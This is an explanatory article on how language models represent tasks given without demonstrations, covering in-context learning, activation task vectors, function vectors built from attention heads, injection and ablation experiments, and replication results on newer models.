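# Conveying a task to a language model without in-context demonstrations: instructions, task vectors and the attention heads behind them

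## What examples in a prompt do, and the other ways to state a task

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes how likely each entry in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. People get it to do particular jobs by choosing the text, which is called the prompt. Given the prompt "Japan → Tokyo, Chile → Santiago, France → Paris, Egypt →", a competent model continues with "Cairo", although nothing in the prompt mentions capitals. Each input-output pair is a demonstration, and the unanswered "Egypt" is the query. In-context learning means doing a task from demonstrations, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers that training sets).

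Most research on the subject goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. Its tests typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as the prompt had room for. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one demonstration added and 71.2% with several. These scores don't show whether GPT-3 learned anything from the demonstrations. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, points out that the GPT-3 paper took no position on whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training, and that practitioners often use "in-context learning" to mean only learning a new task. The definition above doesn't settle the question either.

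### One task, stated four ways

A prompt can state the task with ten country-capital pairs or with a single written instruction. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example instruction "Map a country to its capital city", followed by the query. The two prompts share only the query word "Egypt" and its surrounding format, but a user expects the same answer from both.

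A researcher can also leave the prompt bare and change the model's internal activations while it runs, by inserting a vector (a list of a few thousand numbers) taken from an earlier run on other prompts that contained demonstrations. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, only a country and an arrow, and it produced the capital 19% of the time. It reached 80% with demonstrations, and 72% with the inserted vector and no demonstrations. LLaMA 7B scored 28% with the bare prompt, 80% with demonstrations and 82% with the vector.

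Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, report 83.2% on the same task with a vector built differently. This figure is not directly comparable with the others because they scored only the countries that the model already got right with ten demonstrations. It is the share of those correct answers that the vector recovered.

Finally, a developer can add a small component to the model, such as a few extra input vectors or a small set of extra weights, train it on known country-capital pairs, and keep it in place for every later query. Gradient descent (the usual procedure for adjusting a network to reduce its errors) sets the component's values, whereas the vectors of Hendel and of Todd are taken from an ordinary run of the model, with no training.

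Davidson and colleagues use "task representation" to mean whatever information inside the network leads it to map inputs to the right outputs, not the answer itself. Four ways of stating a task might produce the same representation or four different ones, and it is impossible to tell which from the output alone.

### What demonstrations supply

To measure the effect of a vector or an instruction, researchers need a prompt that doesn't convey the task. They use two such prompts, which differ more than one might expect.

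A zero-shot prompt contains a query, such as "Egypt →", but no demonstrations. The term is ambiguous because *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* applied it to prompts that still contained a written instruction, whereas in most work on task vectors the prompt contains only the query.

A shuffled-label prompt keeps the demonstrations but mixes up their outputs, as in "Japan → Paris, Chile → Tokyo, France → Santiago, Egypt →". The pairs no longer match countries to their capitals, but the prompt still shows that inputs are countries, that answers are capital cities, and that an answer follows the arrow. Todd and colleagues found that, across six simple tasks, GPT-J answered 39.1% of queries correctly from shuffled-label prompts and 5.5% from zero-shot prompts. Llama 2 with 70 billion weights answered 52.3% and 8.2% correctly. A method that does well on shuffled-label prompts may therefore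 owe part of its success to the remaining clues, so a zero-shot prompt is the harder test.

Recent models also depend on being told what to do. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 scored 0% on a word-translation task with no demonstrations and 68.75% with eight. Presumably the model could already translate, but nothing in the prompt indicated that it should. Demonstrations add less when the prompt already states the task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they raised the same model's score from 58.76% to 90.75%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights went from 26.26% to 24.24%, a loss of four questions, which is noise.

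### Why leave the demonstrations out

The plainest reason to leave out demonstrations is the computation they add. Without caching, a model has to process them again for each new query, and every token (a word or piece of a word) interacts with every token before it. Serving systems can cache the part of the prompt that never changes, which reduces the computation but doesn't eliminate it. According to *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025), inference computation grows with the square of the prompt's length when nothing is cached, and roughly with the number of cached tokens times the number of new ones when the demonstrations are cached. For example, 1,500 tokens of demonstrations and a 50-token query (invented figures) require about 2.4 million token-to-token interactions without a cache and about 77,500 with one, while the query alone requires 2,500.

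The other reason is that results depend on the choice and order of demonstrations. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) repeats a much-cited finding that order alone can change accuracy by tens of percentage points. Newer measurements show a smaller effect. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten sets of demonstrations, each in ten orders, on fifteen models, including OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. Accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2.0 points when they reordered a fixed set and about 2.3 when they swapped one set for another. If the scores are normally distributed, the best and worst of ten orders would typically differ by about six points, which is still a nuisance. For GPT-5-nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of demonstrations.

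Li and colleagues searched for a good order of examples by trying up to 128 orders on a development set, and came within a few percent of the best order's performance. About 250 labelled examples were enough for the search. But someone with that many labelled examples has less need for an eight-example prompt, and the best order for one mathematics dataset did no better than a random order on another.

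A task vector solves the first problem but does not fully solve the second, because its accuracy still depends on which demonstrations it was built from. When Xiong and colleagues rebuilt a vector of Todd's type from ten random draws of eight demonstrations, its accuracy on a task called Deduplicate was 55.8% with a standard deviation of 5.8 points. But the user draws the demonstrations only once, before deployment, and can test the vector then and discard a bad one.

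### The parts of the model that matter here

These models are transformers, which split text into tokens, assign each token a vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. GPT-J has 28 layers, and each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers.

Two kinds of component change a hidden state. An attention head computes a weight for the current token and each earlier one, then outputs a weighted average of vectors it derives from those tokens. This lets it copy information from earlier tokens into the current one. GPT-J has 16 heads in each layer, 448 in all. The feed-forward block (or multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. Information from the demonstrations can therefore reach the end of the prompt only through attention heads, which is why the search for task vectors has concentrated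 on them.

Each component adds its output to what is already there. In the notation of Todd and colleagues, for the last token of the prompt:

$$h(l) = h(l-1) + m(l) + \sum_j a(l,j)$$

Here $h(l)$ is the hidden state after layer $l$, $m(l)$ is the output of that layer's feed-forward block, and $a(l,j)$ is the output of the layer's attention head $j$. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the hidden state into a score for each word in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

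An invented example with three numbers in place of 4,096 shows the arithmetic. Suppose the prompt ends in "Egypt →", the layer is the last one, and it has two heads:

- the hidden state coming in is $h(l-1) = (0, 1, 2)$
- head 1, which draws on the demonstrations, outputs $a(l,1) = (2, 0, 0)$
- head 2 outputs $a(l,2) = (0, 1, 0)$
- the feed-forward block outputs $m(l) = (1, 0, -1)$

The sum is $h(l) = (3, 2, 1)$. Suppose the unembedding's row for "Cairo" is $(1, 1, 0)$ and its row for "Egypt" is $(0, 1, 2)$. Multiplying each row by $h(l)$ entry by entry and adding the results gives "Cairo" a score of 5 and "Egypt" a score of 4. If these were the only two words, "Cairo" would have a probability of 73%.

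The contribution of the demonstrations to a single head can even be written down exactly. Xiong and colleagues split a head's output $u$ as

$$u = w\,u' + b$$

where $u'$ is what the head would output if its attention skipped the demonstrations, $w$ is the share of attention that falls on everything else, and $b$ is the part that the head copies from the demonstrations. A head that spends 60% of its attention on the demonstrations has $w = 0.4$: it shrinks its ordinary output to 40% and adds $b$. The identity holds for any input, but it describes one head at a time. The hidden states from which the head computes $u'$ already carry traces of the demonstrations from lower layers, so $u'$ is not what the head would produce on a zero-shot prompt.

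### Injection and ablation

Because the model's internal state is a sum of vectors, a researcher can pause the computation, change one of those vectors, and let it continue. Nearly all the evidence about task vectors comes from two experiments of this kind.

Ablation replaces a component's output with an uninformative value, such as zeros or an average over unrelated prompts, to see what the model loses without it. In the toy example, setting head 1 to $(0, 0, 0)$ while holding the rest fixed leaves a hidden state of $(1, 2, 1)$. "Cairo" now scores 3 and "Egypt" 4, so the probability of "Cairo" falls from 73% to 27%.

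Injection does the opposite. Suppose a zero-shot prompt leaves the model in that same state, $(1, 2, 1)$. Adding the vector $(2, 0, 0)$ restores $(3, 2, 1)$, and the model again outputs "Cairo", this time without demonstrations. Todd and colleagues also add a vector, whereas Hendel and colleagues overwrite the whole hidden state with one from another run. The toy example is misleading in one respect, because its vector goes straight into the unembedding. In real models, Todd and colleagues got strong effects from injecting at the early and middle layers and almost none at the last ones, so the later layers must do much of the computation that turns the vector into an answer.

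Injecting a vector tests whether the model uses it, whereas a classifier trained on hidden states shows only a correlation. Suppose such a classifier tells country-capital prompts from antonym prompts 99% of the time. It may be detecting that one kind of prompt is full of place names, and the model may not use that fact when it picks an answer. An injection changes one vector and holds the prompt and the weights fixed, so if the answer changes, the vector changed it. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for reading and editing internal states, likewise distinguishes information that a network uses from correlations that it passively encodes.

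Interventions also have limits. A successful injection shows that a vector is enough to trigger the task, but not that the model relies on that vector when given real demonstrations. Ablation tests reliance more directly, but another head may compensate and hide the effect, or accuracy may collapse because the ablation damaged the model in general. Careful studies therefore add controls, such as injecting a random vector of the same size or testing the model on unrelated tasks.

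Both experiments also require access to the model's internals, which commercial providers rarely give. The studies by Hendel, Todd, Davidson and Xiong all use open models with at most 70 billion weights, and it is unknown how far their results apply to the largest commercial systems.

### Two different things called a task vector

The phrase "task vector" first meant something else. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned a model on a task (that is, trained it further on examples of the task) and subtracted the old weights from the new:

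$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

Adding $\lambda\tau$ to a model's weights, where $\lambda$ is a number the user tunes, moves the model towards the task, and subtracting it moves the model away. For instance, fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracting the resulting vector from the original model cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left the share at 4.8%.

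Hendel and colleagues say in a footnote that they gave the existing term "task vector" a second meaning because the motivation is similar, but the vectors themselves are different. A weight-difference vector for GPT-J would have about 6 billion entries, would require fine-tuning to make, and would change how the model processes every prompt until someone removed it. An activation task vector has 4,096 entries and acts only in the runs and at the tokens where someone injects it. The older, weight-difference sense is still in use, as in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), so a paper with "task vector" in its title may be about either. Below, "task vector" means a vector in activation space that makes the model do a task when injected.

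## Taking the task from a single hidden state

The simplest task vector method is to save one hidden state from a run with demonstrations and put it into a run without them. Hendel and colleagues published this method in December 2023, and researchers still use it as a baseline for newer methods. Todd and colleagues, whose vector combines the outputs of several attention heads, say the two groups made their discoveries independently and at the same time.

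### The procedure

For the country-capital task, the method goes as follows:

1. Write a few demonstrations and end the prompt with a query whose answer nobody needs, called a dummy query: "Japan → Tokyo, Chile → Santiago, France → Paris, Kenya →".
2. Run the model on this prompt and save the hidden state of the last token (the arrow after "Kenya") after layer $L$. This is the task vector, $\theta$.
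3. Start a new run on the real query alone, "Egypt →".
4. At layer $L$, replace the arrow's hidden state with $\theta$, and let the remaining layers finish the computation.
5. Try this with different values of $L$ on a separate set of queries, and keep the layer that gives the highest accuracy.

Step 4 erases everything in the arrow's hidden state. The layers above $L$ can still get the query's country by attending to the token "Egypt". The last token of the new prompt doesn't have to be an arrow, as Hendel and colleagues point out. Step 4 erases that token's hidden state at layer $L$, and no token comes after it that could have copied anything from it before then.

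The dummy query keeps the answer to the real query out of the saved state. If the first prompt had ended in "Egypt →", the first $L$ layers could already have retrieved Cairo, and a correct answer after the injection would show only that the saved state contained the word. A state saved after "Kenya →" might contain Nairobi, but that would make the answer wrong. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the query instead of using a dummy, but this performed poorly. To check that the choice of dummy makes little difference, they built 50 vectors per task on LLaMA 7B, each with different demonstrations and a different dummy query. Vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks.

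In an ordinary prompt, the layers above $L$ can still attend to the demonstrations, so the model could compare "Egypt" with each of the earlier countries just before it answers. Running the real query alone also prevents this, so any information about the task has to come through $\theta$.

Using separate queries in step 5 is standard practice, because choosing the best of LLaMA 30B's 60 layers on the test queries would partly select for luck. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in the three LLaMA models, which have 32, 40 and 60 layers. The paper doesn't explain the peak, but a plausible reason is that at an early layer, the arrow hasn't yet collected enough information from the demonstrations. At a late layer, its hidden state may already be turning into the answer for Kenya, with too few layers left to look up anything about Egypt.

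### Demonstrations as a parameter

Hendel and colleagues describe their result in terms of statistical learning theory, where a hypothesis class is a family of functions that have the same form and differ only in a parameter. Linear classifiers are the standard example. Each one computes $\theta \cdot x$ for an input $x$, and training uses the examples to pick $\theta$, after which they are no longer needed. A nearest-neighbour method has no such parameter and instead keeps all its examples, searching them for the closest match to each new input.

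A transformer could work in either way, since attention gives every layer access to the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues argue that it works more like the linear classifier. With $T$ for the model, $S$ for the demonstrations and $x$ for the query, their claim is

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \theta), \qquad \theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$$

The first $L$ layers carry out the learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$, which turns the demonstrations into $\theta$. The remaining layers carry out the rule application $f$, which applies $\theta$ to the query. The weights in $f$ are the same for every task. If $\theta$ comes from country-capital pairs, $f(\text{Egypt}; \theta)$ should be "Cairo", and if it comes from country-continent pairs, it should be "Africa".

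The term "learning algorithm" may overstate what $\mathcal{A}$ does. No demonstration mentions Cairo, so the fact must come from the model's weights, and $\theta$ only has to indicate which kind of fact to retrieve. The equation therefore does not show whether the model learns the task or recognises it.

### How much accuracy the vector keeps

The experiments covered 18 tasks, all with single-token answers. Six involve manipulating letters or lists of letters, four translating single words between English and French or Spanish, four changing a word's form or finding its opposite, and four recalling facts. The seven models were LLaMA with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, Pythia with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion, and GPT-J with 6 billion.

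Hendel and colleagues report that the vector kept around 80 to 90% of the accuracy that the models had with demonstrations, while the bare prompt reached only 10 to 20%. Some of their results for LLaMA 7B, with an average worked out from all 18 tasks:

| Task | Bare prompt | Vector | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First item of a list | 87% | 98% | 100% |
| Next letter | 3% | 94% | 88% |
| Previous letter | 4% | 52% | 53% |
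| Lowercase to uppercase | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Verb to "-ing" form | 0% | 74% | 90% |
| French to English | 15% | 66% | 70% |
| Average of 18 tasks | 13% | 76% | 84% |

Results varied widely around the average. With the vector instead of demonstrations, LLaMA 7B lost 40 points on the simple uppercase-letter task, and GPT-J lost 54 points on the lowercase one. Pythia 2.8B did both perfectly with the vector, but it scored only 26% on English to Spanish, against 76% with demonstrations, while LLaMA 7B lost nothing on that task. No type of task was reliably easy or hard across the seven models.

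Small differences in the table mean little. The vector's accuracies in this comparison are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 test queries per task. At 80% accuracy, a score from 50 queries has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so the vector's higher score on "next letter" may be due to chance. But the vector beat the demonstrations on that task in five of the seven models, by 20 points in Pythia 12B.

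The paper describes its tasks as simple. It doesn't test arithmetic reasoning or answers longer than one token, and it doesn't explain how the model forms the vector or how the later layers use it.

### When the vector and the demonstrations disagree

A model that still has its demonstrations might not depend on such a vector, because its upper layers could still attend to them. To test this, Hendel and colleagues gave the model demonstrations of one task and injected the vector of another. The two tasks took the same inputs but required different outputs. For example, the demonstrations might map each letter to the next one (a → b) while the vector came from a prompt that mapped letters to capitals (a → A).

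| Demonstrated task | Injected task | Accuracy on the demonstrated task, no injection | Accuracy on the injected task, with injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Uppercase | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95% | 78% |
| Present to past tense | Present to "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

When the demonstrations and the injected vector conflicted, the model usually followed the vector. The two accuracies in each row come from separate runs, so they don't add up to 100%, but the accuracy with the injection still limits how often the model can have given the demonstrated answer. The next letter is never the same as the capital, so a model that gave the capital 77% of the time can have given the next letter at most 23% of the time, down from 92% without the injection. In the verb pair, the model can have given the demonstrated answer at most 5% of the time.

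The list pair is weaker evidence than it looks, because LLaMA 7B picks the first item of a list 87% of the time from the bare prompt, and LLaMA 30B does so 96% of the time. Overwriting the arrow's hidden state with almost any vector might make a model go back to picking the first item. Injecting a random vector would have tested this, but the paper reports no such control. The verb pair doesn't have this problem, since all seven models scored 0% on the "-ing" task from the bare prompt.

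The experiment also somewhat favored the injected vector over the demonstrations. The injection erased any information from the demonstrations that had reached the arrow in the first $L$ layers, so they could influence the answer only through the layers above. Hendel and colleagues conclude that the model mainly relies on $\theta$ and largely disregards the demonstrations. The experiment supports this only for the upper layers, which didn't retrieve enough from the demonstrations to undo the injection. The equation predicts this, because $f$ isn't supposed to need $S$. However, the result comes from three pairs of tasks, and the paper doesn't say which of the seven models produced it.

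### What later studies kept

The closest replication on recent models is Google DeepMind's *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025). Li, Campbell and colleagues followed the whole procedure on Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights and Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion. They used eight demonstrations and dummy queries, and chose the layer using 50 held-out queries per task. Their prompts had the form "Q: Germany A: Berlin", so they read and replaced the hidden state at the last colon instead of at an arrow. Middle layers again worked best.

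They also ran two tests that the original paper had not. First, they varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 32, and the Gemma vectors improved as the number grew on 12 of 14 simple tasks (the other two involve counting). Second, they tried other tokens in place of the last one, which Hendel and colleagues had chosen because it seemed natural. They saved the hidden states of tokens that recur in every prompt, such as the "Q" and the line break before "A", and injected each at the matching place. Accuracy stayed near zero for most tasks, so the last token is nearly the only one that works.

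*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) also takes its vectors from the last arrow, but notes that combining several layers and several arrows gives better ones. In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), Han, Song and colleagues study a division much like that between $\mathcal{A}$ and $f$, which they call encoding and decoding. They find that the two emerge together as a small transformer trains on artificial tasks. Xiong and colleagues instead change how the layer is chosen, picking the one that makes the model's own answers from a run with demonstrations most likely, so they don't need labelled queries.

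*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) keeps only the replacement step of Hendel and colleagues' method. Its vectors are hidden states saved while Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen 2.5 7B reasons through a question step by step. Each vector replaces the last token's hidden state, at the same layer, in a prompt that asks only for the answer. The paper uses no dummy query because it tests whether a state from the reasoning can recover the right answer to the same question. Success may therefore mean that the vector contains the answer, a possibility that Hendel and colleagues took care to exclude.

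### Accuracy on newer models

Whether the figure of 80 to 90% holds on newer models depends on the measure. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, ran the method as a baseline on eight text-classification datasets, with 30 demonstrations and a layer chosen for each task using 32 labelled examples. Xiong and colleagues ran it with eight demonstrations on models trained to follow instructions. The table compares some results from both studies with the 2023 average for LLaMA 7B. "Accuracy kept" is the vector's score divided by the score with demonstrations. "Gain recovered" is the share of the improvement that demonstrations gave over the bare prompt that the vector reproduced.

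| Model and test | Bare prompt | Vector | Demonstrations | Accuracy kept | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, 18 tasks (2023) | 13% | 76% | 84% | 91% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, singular to plural | 11% | 75% | 83% | 91% | 89% |
| Qwen3 8B, English to French | 0% | 49% | 69% | 72% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, eight classification sets | 63% | 71% | 83% | 86% | 38% |
| Qwen3 8B, eight classification sets | 70% | 76% | 86% | 88% | 36% |

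On the classification sets, across the five models that Kwon and colleagues tested, the vector kept 81 to 88% of the accuracy reached with demonstrations and recovered 35 to 43% of the gain, meaning the accuracy that the demonstrations added. By accuracy kept alone, the vector seems to do as well as in 2023, but the gain is the fairer measure. The model chooses among a few fixed labels and gets most of them right with no help, so a vector that did nothing would still have kept 81% of Qwen3 8B's accuracy.

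These averages also combine very different results. When Qwen 2.5 7B judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, the vector raised its accuracy from 55% to 94%, as high as demonstrations did. When the same model distinguished subjective sentences from objective ones, the vector raised its accuracy from 49% to 55%, while demonstrations raised it to 90%.

The replications sometimes disagree. Li, Campbell and colleagues list English to French among four tasks on which the vector recovered less than half of the accuracy in Qwen3 models of every size, whereas Xiong and colleagues kept 63% of it with the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 and 72% with the 8-billion one. Both groups translated single words, but they used different prompt formats and chose the layer differently, and either difference could account for the gap. The original paper had avoided longer answers, but Xiong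 and colleagues got good results on one kind. With the vector, the four models converted strings of 5 to 12 letters to uppercase with 87 to 95% accuracy, though they almost always failed to reverse such strings.

All these comparisons inject the vector into a prompt without demonstrations, so they don't test whether newer models would also follow the vector when demonstrations in the prompt contradict it.

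The saving in computation is easier to confirm. On Llama 3.1 8B, Kwon and colleagues measured 0.224 seconds per query with demonstrations, 0.022 with the bare prompt and 0.024 with the vector. Making the vector took about 28 seconds, so it saves time over demonstrations only after about 140 queries, and its accuracy was 12 points lower.

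## Finding the attention heads that carry the task

Hendel and colleagues' task vector is a whole hidden state, so it contains everything the model has gathered at the last token, whether or not it relates to the task. Todd and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task to that token, and built what they call a function vector from those heads alone.

They first tried a simpler method, averaging the last token's hidden state over many antonym prompts and adding the average to the hidden state of a zero-shot prompt. At layer 12 of GPT-J, this produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. Most of what goes into a hidden state presumably has little to do with antonyms, so they then measured each head's contribution separately.

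### From single heads to a function vector

For GPT-J, the procedure goes as follows:

1. For each task, run the model on 100 prompts that have ten demonstrations each and that it answers correctly. Average each head's output at the last token over these prompts.
2. Run the model on 25 shuffled-label prompts per task, and record the probability it gives to the correct answer.
3. Run each shuffled-label prompt again, replacing one head's output with that head's average from step 1. Record how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
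4. Repeat step 3 for all 448 heads, and average each head's results over the prompts and then over the tasks.
5. Keep the ten heads with the highest averages.
6. For the task at hand, add up the average outputs of these ten heads from step 1. The sum is the function vector.
7. Add the function vector to the last token's hidden state in a new prompt, at layer 9 of 28.

In symbols, the average output of head $j$ in layer $l$ over the set $P_t$ of correctly answered prompts for task $t$ is

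$$\bar{a}^{\,t}(l,j) = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a(l,j;\,p)$$

The rise in step 3 is the head's indirect effect. For a shuffled-label prompt $\tilde{p}$ with correct answer $y$, it is

$$\text{IE}(l,j \mid \tilde{p}) = P\big(y \mid \tilde{p},\; a(l,j) := \bar{a}^{\,t}(l,j)\big) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

where the sign $:=$ stands for the replacement. Write $\tilde{p}_{t,i}$ for shuffled-label prompt number $i$ of task $t$. Averaging over the $n$ prompts of each task, and then over the $K$ tasks, gives the average indirect effect, which ranks the heads:

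$$\text{AIE}(l,j) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{t=1}^{K} \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{IE}(l,j \mid \tilde{p}_{t,i}) \right)$$

If $A$ is the set of top heads, the function vector and the injection are

$$v_t = \sum_{(l,j) \in A} \bar{a}^{\,t}(l,j), \qquad h'(l) = h(l) + v_t$$

Suppose a model is given the shuffled-label prompt "Japan → Paris, Chile → Tokyo, France → Santiago, Egypt →" and assigns "Cairo" a probability of 0.20. Setting one head's output to its average over correct country-capital prompts raises this to 0.27, so the head's indirect effect on this prompt is 0.07. On a second shuffled prompt, which ends in "Kenya →", the same change raises the probability of "Nairobi" from 0.30 to 0.31, an effect of 0.01. The head's average effect on the country-capital task, over these two prompts, is 0.04. If it averages 0.06 on antonyms and 0.02 on English to French, its average over the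 three tasks is also 0.04.

A real head with that score would rank near the top. The highest average indirect effect Todd and colleagues found was about 0.053 in GPT-J, 0.047 in Llama 2 7B and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B. No single head has a large effect, and the vector works only because it combines several.

Averaging over 100 prompts also serves the same purpose as Hendel's dummy query. The prompts end in different countries, so averaging mostly removes what a head outputs about any particular country and keeps what the prompts have in common.

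### Choices behind the ranking

The ranking of heads depends on which uninformative prompt is used to measure their indirect effect. A shuffled-label prompt already shows that the answers are capital cities, so a head that supplies only this fact adds little, and heads score highly mainly by supplying the link between input and output. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) measures the effect on zero-shot prompts instead, where a head can also score by supplying the format or type of answer. Its top heads in GPT-J and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 lie in the middle to late layers, whereas Todd and colleagues found GPT-J's top ten mainly in the early-middle layers. The choice of prompt may not be the reason, because the 2026 paper also used different tasks, which concern negation.

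Testing heads one at a time also misses heads that depend on each other. A head whose output helps only when a second head's output is right will score near zero, and the procedure will leave both out.

Another choice was to make one list of heads for all tasks. For GPT-J, the list is based on 18 tasks on which the model does better than it would by always guessing the most common answer. The same heads scored high on most of these tasks, which supports the idea that they carry tasks in general and not one kind of fact. From the last token, these heads attend mostly to the outputs of the demonstrations, which are the capitals in our example. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025), which applies the method to a model that takes images as well as text, instead chooses ten heads for each task.

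The number of heads to use is a judgement call. GPT-J's accuracy levelled off at about ten heads on most tasks, though some tasks kept improving with more. For larger models, Todd and colleagues used about 2 to 3% of the heads: 20 in Llama 2 7B, 50 in Llama 2 13B and in GPT-NeoX (a 20-billion-weight model), and 100 in Llama 2 70B. In the multimodal study, accuracy peaked at 6 to 12 heads and then fell, because the added heads carried less information about the task and introduced noise.

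Step 7 adds the heads' average outputs at a single layer, even though the heads sit in different layers. One of GPT-J's top ten heads is in layer 24, but its output is added at layer 9 with the rest. Todd and colleagues justify this on the grounds that nearby layers share a vector space, since each layer only adds to the same running sum. They also tried adding each head's average at the head's own layer. On six tasks in GPT-J, this worked about as well overall, though it did worse on translating English to French and better on turning verbs into the past tense. Adding everything at one layer is therefore mostly a convenience, but it lets a researcher vary the layer and see where the vector stops working. Adding the vector a third of the way up worked well in all the models.

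The ranking is also slow. Ranking GPT-J's 448 heads on 18 tasks, with 25 prompts per task, takes 201,600 runs, and Llama 2 70B has more than eleven times as many heads. Researchers can approximate the effects with gradients or use a different ranking measure. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) predict each head's output from its average behavior and measure how much its actual output differs. A large difference marks a head that is responding to the particular prompt. They report that function vectors from heads chosen this way transfer about as well as those from heads chosen by indirect effect, and that choosing them takes a single run of the model.

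### How much the vector recovers

Todd and colleagues tested the vectors on six tasks: antonyms, capitalizing a word, country to capital, English to French, present to past tense, and singular to plural. The table gives average accuracy over the six.

| Model | Heads summed | Injection layer | Zero-shot, without → with vector | Shuffled-label, without → with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 10 of 448 | 9 of 28 | 5.5% → 57.5% | 39.1% → 90.8% |
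| GPT-NeoX | 50 of 2,816 | 15 of 44 | 6.7% → 57.1% | 32.5% → 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 of 5,120 | 26 of 80 | 8.2% → 83.8% | 52.3% → 96.5% |

Like the country-capital score, these figures include only queries that the model already answers correctly with ten demonstrations. Without this filter, GPT-J's zero-shot results fell slightly, and only on a few tasks.

In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, the vector works far better on shuffled-label prompts than on bare ones. This is expected, because the shuffled demonstrations still contain clues.

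On 34 other tasks, the vector reached 46.1% accuracy on zero-shot prompts in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. On prompts with shuffled labels, it reached 80.4% in GPT-J and 93.0% in Llama 2 70B. Many of these tasks require the model to pick an item out of the query itself, such as the one fruit in a list of animals. In GPT-J, the vector had little effect on four tasks: putting a word's first letter in lowercase, naming an athlete's sport, finding synonyms, and judging whether a film review is positive. GPT-J could do all four with demonstrations, so the ten heads were missing something the demonstrations supplied.

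The average of whole hidden states, the simpler vector from the antonym experiment, scored 9.5% on GPT-J's zero-shot prompts across the six tasks and 79.5% with shuffled labels. Hendel's method also uses a whole hidden state, but it replaces the model's hidden state instead of adding to it, and it searches for the best layer. The gap between 9.5% and 57.5% therefore doesn't show the advantage of selecting heads over every method that takes a whole hidden state.

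Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, ran both methods on GPT-J across 15 tasks and found no advantage for function vectors, which averaged 24% on zero-shot prompts against 26% for Hendel's vectors. They counted every query, including those that GPT-J gets wrong with demonstrations, and many of their tasks were harder. That doesn't fully explain the low scores, because function vectors also did worse on the tasks that both studies used, scoring 35% rather than 48% on antonyms and 23% rather than 45% on English to French. The filter mattered little in the earlier check, so something else in the set-up must account for much of the difference. Function vectors again failed on film reviews (0%), synonyms (3%) and athletes' sports (3%).

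Function vectors are therefore useful less for their accuracy than for showing where in the model the task information comes from. A vector built from ten known heads identifies that source, which a saved hidden state cannot do.

### Other templates and ordinary sentences

Todd and colleagues tested whether vectors work in prompts formatted differently from the ones they came from. They took the vectors from prompts in the format "Q: Egypt A: Cairo" and tried them on 20 other templates, such as "input: … output: …" or an arrow between the two words. The vectors raised GPT-J's average accuracy over the six tasks from 6.2% to 40.0% on zero-shot prompts, and from 32.3% to 76.2% on prompts with shuffled labels. The zero-shot figure is 17.5 points below the one for the original template, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points. Todd and colleagues describe the performance as similar to that on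 the original template, which is generous for zero-shot prompts.

Ordinary sentences are a harder test because they don't indicate the task. The next table shows the share of GPT-J's continuations that had the right word within five tokens.

| Task | 'The word "x", means', without → with vector | "When I think of x, I usually", without → with vector |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 1.5% → 55.2% | 0.0% → 61.1% |
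| Capitalize | 5.6% → 94.3% | 12.5% → 76.1% |
| English to French | 0.0% → 51.2% | 0.0% → 19.0% |
| Present to past tense | 0.0% → 49.3% | 0.7% → 16.1% |
| Singular to plural | 0.0% → 82.9% | 0.0% → 36.0% |

The test on capitals used sentences about travel and let the model generate ten tokens. After "If you ever travel to x, you have to visit", adding the vector raised the share of completions that named the capital from 23.2% to 70.4%. Given "When you think of Egypt", GPT-J continued with pyramids and mummies, but with the vector it named Cairo first.

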